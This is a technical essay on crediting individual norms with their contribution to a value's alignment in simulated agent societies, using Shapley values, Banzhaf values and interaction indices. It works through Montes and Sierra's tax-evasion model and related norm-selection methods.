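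Symmetry depends only on the norms' effects on alignment. Even if audits cost the tax office far more than reports cost employers, the two norms still get equal credit unless those costs affect the score. Norms can also be symmetric with respect to one value but not another.

The fourth axiom, additivity, requires that if a designer adds two tables of alignments entry by entry, each norm's share for the combined table is the sum of its shares for the two separate tables. Montes and Sierra do not analyse this axiom, because they see a use for it only when a designer combines several values by a weighted sum. But it also has a role when there is only one value.

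A rule that gives null norms nothing and splits the gain equally among all the others satisfies the first three axioms, since it is also efficient and treats symmetric norms alike. Only additivity excludes it. In the example, this rule would give audits, fines and reports 0.267 each, although fines are indispensable and audits are not.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. (Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives his original list, which has three axioms instead of four because one covers both efficiency and null players.) The example shows how the axioms determine the shares. Its table of gains can be split into simple tables, each with a particular group of norms, where alignment changes by a fixed amount only once the group is complete. Norms outside the group are null and get nothing, while those inside it are symmetric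 and split the amount equally.

| Simple table | Audits | Fines | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 once A and F are in force | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| +0.8 once R and F are in force | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| -0.8 once A, F and R are in force | -0.267 | -0.267 | -0.267 |
| **Total** | **0.133** | **0.533** | **0.133** |

The third line corrects for double counting. Without it, the full norm set would have a gain of 1.6 instead of 0.8. By additivity, the column totals are the Shapley shares. Every table of gains can be split like this in exactly one way, so the argument works for any norm set.

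The four axioms determine the Shapley value for arbitrary games, as *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* explains that Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common always achieve at least as much together as they do separately. The more general result is needed here because norms need not meet this condition. The taxes *a* and *b*, for example, gain 0.4 and 0.6 separately but only 0.2 together.

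One of the axioms is about adding tables of alignments, but a designer usually has only one norm set and one table. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) proved that the axioms need to apply only to a small family of games built from the original one. For norms, this family consists of the tables the designer would get by keeping some of the norms permanently out of force, along with sums and differences of those tables. The designer therefore doesn't need to consider other societies or values.

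The Shapley value can also be characterized without additivity. It is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry and makes each player's credit depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. This last condition seems easier to defend for norms than additivity. It requires only that the credit for audits stay the same if the table changes without changing the effect of audits on any coalition. Equal splitting violates it because the credit for audits would depend on how many of the other norms are null.

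### What other rules give up

| Rule | Audits | Fines | Reports | Total | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.8 | None |
| Banzhaf value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Efficiency |
| Banzhaf value, rescaled | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.8 | Additivity |
| Fixed order F, A, R | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Symmetry |
| Equal split among norms that are not null | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.8 | Additivity |

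The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, also averages marginal contributions but gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{S\cup\{i\},\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{S,\,v}\right)$$

*Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (2014) explains the difference in terms of probability: the Shapley value treats all orders as equally likely, and the Banzhaf value treats all coalitions as equally likely. The Banzhaf assumption amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other norms to decide whether it is in force. In the example, fines add 0.8 to three of the four coalitions they could join, so their Banzhaf value is 0.6. Audits add 0.8 to only one of the four, so their value is 0.2, the same as for reports.

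These credits add up to 1.0, although the norms together raised alignment by only 0.8. According to *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021), the Banzhaf value satisfies a condition called total power instead of efficiency. The total depends on every marginal contribution to every coalition, not just on the alignment with none of the norms and with all of them.

The total can also fall far short of the gain. If ten norms together raise alignment by 1 and all ten are needed for any gain, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten credits add up to about 0.02. The Shapley value gives each norm 1/10.

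One way to make the Banzhaf credits add up to the gain is to rescale them. *TSO-DSOs Stable Cost Allocation for the Joint Procurement of Flexibility* (2021), which compares ways of dividing costs among operators of electricity grids, notes that rescaling restores efficiency but loses another property. Rescaling violates additivity because the scaling factor, which is 0.8 in the example, would be different for another table. The rescaled credits for two tables therefore don't generally add up to those for the combined table. If the original credits add up to zero, rescaling is impossible.

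A simpler rule is to credit each norm with its removal loss, the fall in alignment when that norm is removed from the full set. This needs far fewer simulations but violates efficiency. Naudot and colleagues give the example of three players who achieve a value of 1 together and 0 otherwise. Removing any one player loses the full value, so each is credited with 1 and the credits add up to 3 instead of 1.

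One could also add the norms in a single fixed order, such as the order in which a parliament enacted them. The sum telescopes as before, so the credits add up to the gain, and null norms still get nothing. But audits and reports no longer get equal credit, and the credits depend on the order. If the parliament enacted fines first and audits second, audits get the whole 0.8, but if those two are swapped, fines get it.

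A fixed order makes sense for a historical question, such as how much each reform added at the time, but less sense for norm sets found by a genetic algorithm, because their norms all come into force together. Averaging over every order avoids having to choose one, though it includes some unrealistic orders. A sensible parliament would not introduce fines before it had any way to catch evaders, yet audits and reports get their Shapley shares entirely from the two orders that begin with fines. If the designer dropped those two, fines would get 0.8 in each of the remaining four orders, and audits and reports would get nothing.

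Researchers had applied power indices to norms before Montes and Sierra, but only to measure the power of agents. *Power in Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2009) keeps the rules fixed and varies which agents comply with them. An agent is powerful here if its compliance often decides whether the rules achieve their purpose. A designer can use this measure to avoid rules that fail as soon as one particular agent disobeys. In the tax example, the method could identify an employer whose reports are indispensable, but it would not divide credit between audits and fines.

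### Whether fairness axioms make sense for norms

The axioms can look like principles of fair pay, and it is not obvious why such principles should apply to norms. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, describes a similar list of properties as fair credit assignment among agents that learn to work together. When people earn something jointly, someone who contributed as much as a colleague can object to getting less. A norm has no such claim to credit, so a designer who gave all of it to fines would not be treating audits unfairly.

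One reply is to read the axioms as requirements for sound bookkeeping. Efficiency means that the norms' entries add up to the gain the designer wants to explain. The null-norm axiom assigns zero to norms that never change anything, and symmetry prevents a norm's name from affecting its entry. This reading does not assume that anyone deserves anything. Montes and Sierra come close to it when they explain that the method allocates recognition, not material reward. Naudot and colleagues likewise treat efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom as basic expectations for attributing a result to its inputs.

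Game theorists have also described the Shapley value without appealing to fairness. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, described it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Shapley's description fits norms unchanged, but Hart's fits less well because a norm has no prospects of its own.

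The bookkeeping reply seems right, because a designer can want consistent accounts without thinking that norms have rights. But it supports the Shapley value less strongly than fairness would. Colleagues dividing money have to divide exactly the amount they have. A designer who only wants to know which norms matter most doesn't need the norms' scores to add up to the gain, and could reasonably use the Banzhaf value.

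Some evidence from machine learning suggests that the efficiency axiom is optional when the credits are only a means to an end. Wang and colleagues built one family of learning algorithms that enforces all the Shapley axioms and another that drops efficiency, and found that relaxing axioms improved performance in some settings. Their algorithms train agents rather than evaluate rules, so the result applies to norms only by analogy.

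The reply supports additivity least. A designer with one value and one norm set has nothing to merge, unlike an accountant who combines two ledgers and expects their entries to add up. The requirement that credit depend only on a norm's own marginal contributions is a better foundation here, because it concerns the norm set the designer has. Even so, accepting it means accepting the average over all orders, including those in which fines come before any means of catching evaders.

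## What the tax simulation found

Montes and Sierra applied the method to the tax society three times, once for equality, once for fairness, and once for a combined score that multiplies the two and is high only when both are high. Each time, they searched for a well-aligned norm set and then divided its gain over the baseline among the four norms.

### The three norm sets

Each search started from 100 norm sets with random settings. The genetic algorithm drew two at random and made the better-aligned one a parent. It chose a second parent the same way, then blended the parents' settings. The five best norm sets in each round carried over unchanged to the next. A search could stop once alignment passed 0.9. Otherwise it ended after 50 rounds without improvement or after 500 rounds in total.

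| | Equality | Fairness | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1, tax rates (poorest to richest group) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
| n2, redistribution shares (poorest to richest) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
| n3, probability of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| n4, extra fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| **Alignment** | **0.95** | **0.93** | **0.66** |

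The equality set taxes every group at a moderate rate and pays the money back roughly evenly. Montes and Sierra see this as a compromise, because the transfers have to be large enough to close the gap between rich and poor but not so large that the poor end up richer than the rich.

The fairness set treats the groups much less equally. It takes about 70% of the wealth of the two richest groups at every move and sends most of the fund to the middle groups. Montes and Sierra suggest that undetected evaders tend to rise into the top groups, so taxing those groups heavily and paying the mostly law-abiding middle groups generously pushes evaders down the ranking. The poorest group pays almost nothing and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it cannot leave. The combination set also traps evaders in the poorest group, and it has the highest fine of the three sets, perhaps because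 fines hurt evaders without making honest taxpayers poorer.

The Shapley shares are as follows:

| | Equality | Fairness | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1, tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| n2, redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| n3, detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| n4, fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| **Sum of the shares above** | **0.61** | **1.52** | **0.83** |
| Alignment of the baseline | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |
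| Reported gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

If the standard error of one alignment estimate is at most 0.045, the weights in the Shapley formula for four norms give a standard error of at most about 0.026 for a share and 0.033 for the difference between two shares. The difference between 0.50 and 0.07 in the equality column is therefore much larger than the noise, but noise could account for the order of the three larger shares for fairness.

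### Where the equality comes from

The tax rates get 82% of the credit for equality. In 2021, Montes and Sierra concluded that the gap between rich and poor closes mainly when the authority collects the taxes. The payout is roughly equal, so in their view it raises everyone's wealth by the same amount and doesn't change the gap.

This explanation doesn't fit the Gini index, which divides the gaps between people by mean wealth. A flat tax shrinks the gaps and the mean in the same proportion, so it leaves the index unchanged. An equal payout then raises the mean without changing the gaps, which lowers the index. In an invented example, two people own 20 and 80, which gives an index of 0.3. After a 25% tax they have 15 and 60, and the index is still 0.3. When each gets half of the 25 collected, they have 27.5 and 72.5, and the index falls to 0.225.

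The rates in the equality set are nearly flat. If everybody starts with the average wealth of their group, the first collection lowers the index only from 0.32 to 0.31, and an equal payout then lowers it to 0.22.

The tax rates get their 0.50 largely for an effect that occurs at the payout, because the baseline for n2 already splits the fund equally. The 0.03 for n2 covers only the improvement on that split, such as giving the richest group 13% of the fund instead of 20%, so it is not evidence that a tax authority could keep the money and still achieve equality.

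### Whether the other norms are nearly null

Only the equality set passed Montes and Sierra's monotonicity check. They concluded that every norm in that set except n1 is null or close to null.

That conclusion is too strong for detection. The limit on marginal contributions in a monotone norm set also applies to the removal loss, which is a norm's contribution when it comes last. For $n$ norms, this means

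$$\text{removal loss} \le n \times \text{Shapley share}$$

The removal loss is therefore at most 0.04 for the fine, 0.12 for redistribution and 0.28 for detection. A loss of 0.28 would be nearly half of the total gain of 0.61. The model's rules allow a closer estimate of the actual loss, once one ambiguity in them is resolved.

### What the fine is a fraction of

In both papers, a caught evader pays the evaded tax plus an additional fraction, but neither specifies whether this is a fraction of the tax or of the evader's wealth. In the fairness set, a caught evader in the poorest group would lose 1.56% of its wealth if the fraction applies to the tax and 57% if it applies to wealth. The 2021 paper describes the fine as the evaded taxes "plus some additional percentage", which suggests a fraction of the tax.

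The published results support the same conclusion, although Montes and Sierra don't use them for this purpose. If the fine were a fraction of wealth, detection and the fine would together take money from evaders even with no tax in force. Under the equality settings, an evader would have a 44% chance at every move of losing 61% of its wealth, and after ten moves most evaders would have almost nothing. By a rough calculation, the Gini index would rise from 0.33 to 0.35, lowering equality by about 0.03. Adding the fine to detection would therefore lower alignment, and the equality set would have failed the monotonicity check. Noise is unlikely to have hidden the fall, because starting inequality varies so little between runs that the average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.001.

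The fine seems very likely to be a fraction of the tax. If so, without n1 there is no tax to evade, no fine to impose and no money for the fund to pay out. Every coalition without n1 then stays at the baseline, so removing n1 loses the entire gain in all three norm sets (0.61, 1.52 and 0.88).

This also makes it possible to recover information about single coalitions from the published shares. The difference between two norms' shares is a weighted average of how much better a coalition does with the first norm than with the second, taken over all coalitions that contain neither. For n1 and n3, these coalitions are the empty one and the one with both n2 and n4, each with a weight of 1/3, and the two with only n2 or only n4, each with a weight of 1/6. Adding n3 to any of them achieves nothing because there is no tax. When n1 joins instead, the fine has no effect because nobody catches an evader.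 Writing $g_1$ for the gain over the baseline from the tax rates alone and $g_{12}$ for the gain from the tax rates and redistribution together, this leaves

$$\phi_1 - \phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_1 + g_{12}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the average gain from taxing people without ever catching an evader. It is 0.43 for equality, -0.27 for fairness and -0.25 for the combination.

For equality, this narrows the removal loss of detection. The equality set is monotone, so $g_{12}$ is at least $g_1$, and therefore at least 0.43. Without detection the fine has no effect, so the society's gain is $g_{12}$ and the loss is at most 0.61 - 0.43 = 0.18.

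The actual loss is probably not far below that limit. With a flat tax of 27%, an equal payout and no detection, an evader who starts with 50 contributes nothing, collects ten payments and ends up with about 180, while honest taxpayers stay near 50 on average. Equality is then roughly 0.75, a gain of 0.41. If the tuned tax rates alone do about as well, $g_{12}$ is about 0.45 and the loss from removing detection is about 0.16. That is more than twice detection's share and about a quarter of the total gain, though these estimates come from a hand calculation, not a simulation.

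### Why the tax rates get little credit for fairness

For fairness, the shares of redistribution, detection and the fine are similar, and all are much larger than the share of the tax rates. In 2021, Montes and Sierra treated the fine as less relevant than redistribution and detection because its share was the third largest. In 2022, they placed all three on about the same level. The 2022 reading is better because the fine's share is only 0.04 or 0.05 below detection's, which is little more than the largest possible standard error of such a difference.

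They take the results to mean that rules aimed only at evaders matter no more than a redistribution rule that also hurts honest people. Sierra (2025), in the keynote talk *Machines that now what matters*, shortened this to "dealing with cheaters" as the source of fairness and "collecting taxes" as the source of equality. The summary for fairness leaves out redistribution, whose share of 0.45 is practically the same as detection's.

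Fairness also depends on taxes, even though their share is only 0.19. Removing the tax rates (n1) from the full set loses the whole gain of 1.52. Because n1 comes last in a quarter of the orders, this contributes 0.38 to its share. The contributions from the other orders therefore add up to -0.19. They are negative on balance because taxes without detection make evaders richer than their honest neighbours, which is the opposite of what this definition of fairness requires.

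The same thing happens in the combination set, where Montes and Sierra were surprised to find that the tax rates (n1) had a share of zero, the lowest in the set. They couldn't tell from the share alone whether n1 was null, because the set had failed the monotonicity check, but the rules of the model show that it is not. The other three norms can't work without the tax rates, so removing n1 loses the full gain of 0.88. This loss contributes 0.22 to the share, and the other orders cancel it out almost exactly.

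The failed checks fit this explanation. For both fairness and the combination, the average of $g_1$ and $g_{12}$ is negative, so at least one of them is negative. Taxes therefore lower alignment in at least one coalition without detection, and one such case is enough to make a norm set non-monotone.

### The gap in the combination column

The shares for equality and for fairness each add up to the reported gain. The shares for their combination add up to 0.83, but Montes and Sierra report a sum of 0.88 in a table meant to confirm that the shares add up to the whole gain. Rounding can explain at most 0.025 of the difference, since it can change each of the four shares and the total by at most 0.005.

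Sampling noise could explain the rest, but only if the simulation estimated some alignments more than once. If it estimated each coalition's alignment once and reused the result, the errors would cancel in the telescoping sum and the shares would add up exactly. With new runs for every comparison, the sum could easily be off by a few hundredths. Some shares appear to have been recalculated between the two papers. For the same norm sets, the 2021 paper gives detection a share of 0.08 for equality instead of 0.07, and the fine 0.41 for fairness instead of 0.42.

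The baseline figure for the combination also looks slightly wrong. Under the baseline, the society stays in its starting state, where equality hardly varies between runs, so the combined score should average about 0.34 × -0.59 = -0.20. Montes and Sierra report -0.22. The average over 500 starting states has a standard error of about 0.004, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With a baseline of -0.20, the gain would be 0.86 and the gap would shrink to 0.03, which is still slightly too large to be explained by rounding.

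Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The university's record for Montes's thesis, which reprints the 2022 article, lists an errata sheet but not what it corrects. Montes and Sierra have published their code, so someone could repeat the calculation with one estimate per coalition and see whether the discrepancy disappears. Until then, the order of the three positive shares remains uncertain, because they differ by at most 0.06, barely more than the missing 0.05.

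### One norm set for each value

The shares in each column apply to one norm set, and "optimal" here means the best set found in one search. The search was allowed to stop once alignment passed 0.9, and both the equality and the fairness sets passed that threshold. The search could have ended with a different norm set above 0.9, and the credit might be split differently among its norms.

For example, suppose the equality search had found a flat tax of 27% with exactly equal redistribution, and detection and fines unchanged. A rough calculation puts its alignment just above 0.9, so the search could have stopped there. Redistribution would then be at its baseline settings, and its share would be exactly zero instead of 0.03. That change is small, but nobody knows how much the fairness shares would move, because Montes and Sierra publish only one norm set for each value. Repeating the search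 from several random starts and comparing the shares would show which results are stable.

The combination search never came near 0.9, so it must have ended because it ran out of rounds or stopped improving. A better compromise between equality and fairness may exist.

The columns also describe different tax codes, so comparing them can't establish whether taxes matter more for equality than for fairness. The share of n1 is 0.50 for equality, where the tax is 20% to 35% on everybody, and 0.19 for fairness, where the tax nearly exempts the poorest group and takes 72% from the second richest. Separating the effect of the value from the effect of the tax code would require the shares of a single norm set for both values.

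### Later work

All the published shares come from this one artificial society. In the 2025 keynote, Sierra still presented the Shapley value as a regular step in designing norms, and the tax model was the only worked example.

Montes's thesis also measures alignment in a game where two fishers, Alice and Bob, compete for fishing spots and may fight over them. One alternative set of rules gives a spot to whoever gets there first, and another lets Alice reserve a spot by announcing it in advance. With equality defined from Alice's point of view, alignment is 0.50 under the default rules, 0.76 when the first to arrive wins, and 0.84 with announcements. Each figure is for a whole set of rules, and the thesis doesn't divide the credit among the individual rules.

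A Shapley calculation might be easier to justify for the fishers than for the taxpayers. Montes writes the rules of the fishing game as if-then statements with priorities, and a new rule overrides a default rule when the two conflict. Leaving out a new rule puts the default back in force, so the designer wouldn't have to invent settings to represent its absence. The shares would then measure the improvement over the default rules, under which the fishers may still fight.

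## Norms that depend on or duplicate one another

Montes and Sierra present the Shapley value as a way to examine how individual norms interact. The calculation accounts for interactions because a norm's marginal contribution depends on which other norms are already in force. But it averages these contributions into one number per norm, so very different norm sets can have the same shares. The table shows three invented pairs of norms.

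| | Each useless alone | Each sufficient alone | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with neither norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment with the first only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alignment with the second only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alignment with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each norm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Interaction** | **+1** | **-1** | **0** |

If a society drops either norm in a pair, it loses the whole gain with the first pair, none of it with the second, and half of it with the third.

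The interaction in the last row is the gain from both norms together minus the sum of the gains from each separately. Leaving out the subscript for the value, it is

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{\{1,2\}} - \mathrm{Algn}_{\{1\}} - \mathrm{Algn}_{\{2\}} + \mathrm{Algn}_{N_{bsl}}$$

Two norms are complementary when each makes the other more useful, and their interaction is then positive. Norms that can replace each other are substitutable and have a negative interaction.

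A negative interaction can also mean that two norms interfere with each other. The overshooting taxes *a* and *b* gain 0.4 and 0.6 separately but only 0.2 together, so their interaction is -0.8. If *a* merely duplicated part of what *b* does, together they would still gain 0.6, and the interaction would be -0.4.

When a set has only two norms, each norm's share is the gain it produces alone plus half the interaction between them. Tax *a* gets 0.4 - 0.4 = 0 because the penalty for interference cancels its gain.

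### Dividends for groups of norms

With three or more norms, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are in force. One way to keep track is to give each group of norms only the part of its gain that smaller groups inside it do not explain. Game theorists call this amount a Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. For a group $S$ it is

$$d(S) = \left(\mathrm{Algn}_S - \mathrm{Algn}_{N_{bsl}}\right) - \sum_{\emptyset \ne T \subsetneq S} d(T)$$

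where $T$ runs over all the smaller groups inside $S$. The dividend of a single norm is what it gains alone, and the dividend of a pair is the interaction defined above.

In the earlier example of audits (A), fines (F) and reports (R), the dividends are 0.8 for AF, 0.8 for RF, -0.8 for AFR and zero for every other set. These are the amounts in the simple tables that the uniqueness argument used. The negative dividend corrects for double counting and doesn't mean that the three norms harm one another.

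A Shapley share splits each dividend equally among the members of its group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

If the norms come into force one at a time, the dividend of $S$ is added when the last member of $S$ joins. Each member is last in the same fraction of the possible orders, so the Shapley value splits the dividend equally among them.

Splitting dividends equally also loses the information about groups. A share of 0.5 could come from the norm alone or be half of a dividend of 1 that it shares with another norm. The dividends themselves lose nothing, because the dividends of all the groups inside a coalition add up to that coalition's gain. But there is one dividend for every coalition with at least one norm, so the dividends don't summarise the table of alignments.

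### An average interaction for each pair

The Shapley interaction index lies between these two extremes. It gives one number for each pair of norms by averaging their interaction over the coalitions of the other norms:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{S\cup\{i,j\}} - \mathrm{Algn}_{S\cup\{i\}} - \mathrm{Algn}_{S\cup\{j\}} + \mathrm{Algn}_S\right)$$

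The interaction between audits and fines is 0.8 when reports are absent. It is zero when reports are in force, because reports and fines already achieve the full gain and audits add nothing. The two cases have equal weight, so the index is 0.4.

| Norms | Dividend | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and fines | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Reports and fines | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Audits and reports | 0 | -0.4 |

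The two measures differ for audits and reports. Their dividend is zero because, without fines, they achieve nothing separately or together. With fines, each achieves 0.8 alone and the two together also achieve 0.8, so their interaction is -0.8. The other measure averages the interactions with and without fines, which gives -0.4.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived such indices from axioms, much as Shapley derived his formula. The three basic ones are linearity, symmetry and a condition on dummy players. A dummy player adds the same amount to every coalition, so it should have no interaction with anyone. A further recursive axiom singles out the indices that extend the Shapley and Banzhaf values from single players to groups. (For a pair among three norms, the two versions agree. They differ from four norms on, because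 the Banzhaf version gives every coalition of the other norms the same weight.)

The recursion also means that the index of norms $i$ and $j$ is the share $i$ would have if $j$ were permanently in force, minus the share $i$ would have if $j$ were permanently absent. Without employers' reports, audits and fines would split the gain of 0.8 equally, so audits would get 0.4. With reports permanently in force, audits would get nothing, so the index of audits and reports is -0.4.

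### What a designer can learn from the indices

Audits and reports have equal shares of 0.133, which shows that they are equally useful on average but not that they are alternatives. If audits, fines and reports instead worked independently and raised alignment by 0.133, 0.533 and 0.133 respectively, their shares would be the same, but all the interactions would be zero. A designer who saw only the shares couldn't tell these two norm sets apart, although the difference matters when deciding whether to delete a norm.

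The indices also show that complementarity isn't transitive. Audits complement fines and fines complement reports, but audits and reports are substitutes.

Like a share, an index is an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. In a hypothetical case, two norms together raise alignment by 0.4 but lower it by 0.4 when a third norm is also in force, and no other coalition has any effect. The two norms' interaction is +0.4 without the third norm and -0.4 with it, so their index is zero. The dividends show both effects, with 0.4 for the pair and -0.8 for all three.

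Once the designer has an alignment for every coalition, computing dividends and indices requires no further simulation. But the number of results grows quickly:

| Norms | Shares | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Dividends also get noisier as the number of norms grows. If each alignment is estimated from 500 separate runs, its standard error is at most about 0.045. A dividend for $k$ norms combines $2^k$ alignments with equal weight, so its standard error can reach $0.045 \times \sqrt{2^k}$. This limit is 0.09 for two norms, 0.18 for four and more than 1.4 for ten, where the estimate is useless unless the real errors are far below the limit. The pair indices are much less noisy because averaging cancels much of the error. With four norms, the standard error of an index is at most about 0.047. For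 most designers, the shares together with the pair indices are probably the best compromise.

### Relations declared in advance

Other researchers have described how norms relate without measuring alignment. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) consider a regulator who must choose from a pool of candidate norms and first declares how those norms are related. They use three relations, illustrated with rules for an airport border.

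| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | One norm covers everything that another covers | A duty for all passengers to fill in a form, and the same duty for visitors only |
| Exclusivity | The two norms cannot be in force together | Permission for everyone to cross without formalities, and a duty to register one's passport |
| Substitutability | Either norm can take the other's place | A duty to register one's passport, and a duty to fill in a form with the same details |

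A sound norm set, in their terminology, contains no two norms that stand in any of these relations. It also cannot contain every special case of a general norm. For example, requiring locals to fill in the form and requiring visitors to fill it in together amount to requiring all passengers to do so, so the regulator may choose at most one of these two separate duties.

Substitutability and generalisation correspond to negative interactions, but they are all-or-nothing, so two norms that overlap by a third must be declared either substitutes or unrelated. That declaration also applies to every value, whereas an interaction depends on the value the designer is scoring. For example, passport registration and a form may be equally good for safety, but one may intrude much more on privacy. Exclusivity has no corresponding interaction, because two norms that can't be in force together have no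 joint alignment to compare with their separate ones.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues took generalisation and substitutability from Javier Morales and colleagues, who had also identified complementarity in 2015. LION, the system Morales and colleagues developed, creates norms for a society of agents while it is running. It is designed to prevent undesired states with few norms while leaving the agents as much freedom as possible. In traffic, for example, a duty to give way to cars from the left restricts drivers less than a duty to give way to every approaching car. LION learns from the running society which norms are substitutable and which are complementary, and uses this to choose among them. That makes it closer to the interaction index than a list of declared relations is, although its norms are meant to prevent conflicts between agents rather than to serve a moral value.

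Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues added exclusivity, which can stop a regulator from choosing two norms that duplicate each other. They didn't adopt complementarity, so their rules have no relation for a norm that is useless without another. A regulator could choose fines without any means of catching evaders, and the norm set would still be sound.

Relations like these can also limit which coalitions make sense. Removing norms from a sound norm set can't create a forbidden pair, but a designer might want to rule out coalitions that have fines and no way to catch evaders. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) extends interaction indices to such cases. It covers antimatroids, among other structures. An antimatroid is a family of coalitions in which each can be built up one member at a time and merging any two gives another permitted coalition.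 Banning fines on their own in the tax example leaves seven coalitions, which form an antimatroid. Exclusive norms don't fit this structure, because each may be in force alone but the two may not be in force together.

### When the norms' effects add up

If a norm adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, its Shapley share is that amount, because the share averages its marginal contributions over all orders. If this holds for every norm, all dividends for groups of two or more norms are zero, and so are all interaction indices.

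The method Serramia and colleagues published in 2018 has this form for moral values. The regulator declares, on a scale from -1 to +1, how strongly each norm supports each value. The method assigns each value a utility, which is higher for values the society prefers. A norm's total support $u(n)$ is the sum of its declared support for each value times that value's utility, and a norm set's support is the sum over its norms. Each norm's Shapley share is then exactly $u(n)$, so no separate Shapley calculation is needed.

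The full objective is slightly different, because it also rewards norm sets that represent many of the proposed norms and penalises costs:

$$\frac{w_r}{R_{max}}\sum_{n} r(n) \;+\; w_c\left(y - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{n} c(n)\right) \;+\; \frac{w_v}{V_{max}}\sum_{n} u(n)$$

The sums run over the selected norms. Here $r(n)$ measures how many proposals norm $n$ represents, $c(n)$ is its cost and $b$ is the budget. $R_{max}$ and $V_{max}$ put the terms on comparable scales, and the three weights $w$ add up to 1. The term $y$ is 1 if the regulator selects at least one norm and 0 otherwise.

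Everything except $y$ is additive. The first norm to join adds all of $w_c$ and later norms add none of it, so each norm's Shapley share includes an equal part of $w_c$. With equal weights and four selected norms, that part is 1/12. Each pair of norms also gets an interaction index of -1/9, as if the norms duplicated one another. This interaction comes from how the formula converts low cost into a high score, so the regulator can learn nothing about the norms from it.

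An additive score doesn't account for duplication, so the relations between norms must be declared. If registration and the form each have a support of 0.5, the formula credits the two together with 1, even if the second adds nothing to safety. The ban on selecting substitutes together prevents this double counting, but no similar rule prevents the formula from crediting fines with support that they have only when combined with audits.

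The airport example also shows how much the scores depend on the declarations. Permission to cross freely fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the duty for locals to fill in a form does the reverse. Their supports therefore cancel out, so selecting both norms gives the same score as selecting no norms. Yet Serramia and colleagues give this pair as one of two best choices when only moral values count. Their result fits their formula if one ignores the demotions, which their diagram also leaves out.

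Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, use a similar example but declare free crossing exclusive with every formality, which rules out such a pair. They also criticise the additive score because many norms that support a minor value can outweigh one that supports the most important value. For example, if free movement has a utility of 1 and safety 0.6, two norms for safety score 1.2 and outweigh one norm for free movement.

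Their alternative ranks norm sets without scoring them. If one norm ranks above all the others, every norm set that contains it ranks above every set that doesn't. This removes the bias towards larger numbers of norms, but it also means the Shapley formula can't divide credit among the norms, because subtracting one rank from another doesn't give a meaningful gain.

### Whether norms are compatible by construction

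Montes and Sierra don't use relations such as exclusivity, because they consider norms compatible by construction when the norms control different aspects of a transition. They are right if "compatible" means that all the norms can be in force together. In the tax model, no tax rate makes it impossible to detect an evader or to pay out the common fund. But norms that regulate different things can still duplicate one another, as audits and reports do, or undermine one another, as the overshooting taxes do.

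The tax model also has strong interactions. Montes and Sierra don't publish any, but much about them can be inferred from the model's rules and the published shares. Without the tax rates (n1), the society stays in its starting state if the fine (n4) is a fraction of the evaded tax. The fine also has no effect without detection (n3). Nine of the fifteen dividends must therefore be zero whatever the settings. The other six belong to n1 alone and to five groups that contain it. Redistribution, detection and the fine have no dividends of their own, so all their credit comes from interactions that involve the tax rates.

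For fairness, these interactions reverse the effect of the tax rates. According to the published shares, the gain from the tax rates alone and the gain from the tax rates with redistribution add up to -0.54. The baseline's fairness is -0.59 and the scale ends at -1, so neither gain can be lower than -0.41. Both are therefore between -0.41 and -0.13, which means that taxes without detection lower fairness with or without the redistribution norm. With all four norms in force, the gain is +1.52. The dividends of the four groups that contain both n1 and n3 must make up the difference, so they add up to at least 1.65, more than the whole gain. In the equality set, the same four dividends add up to at most 0.18.

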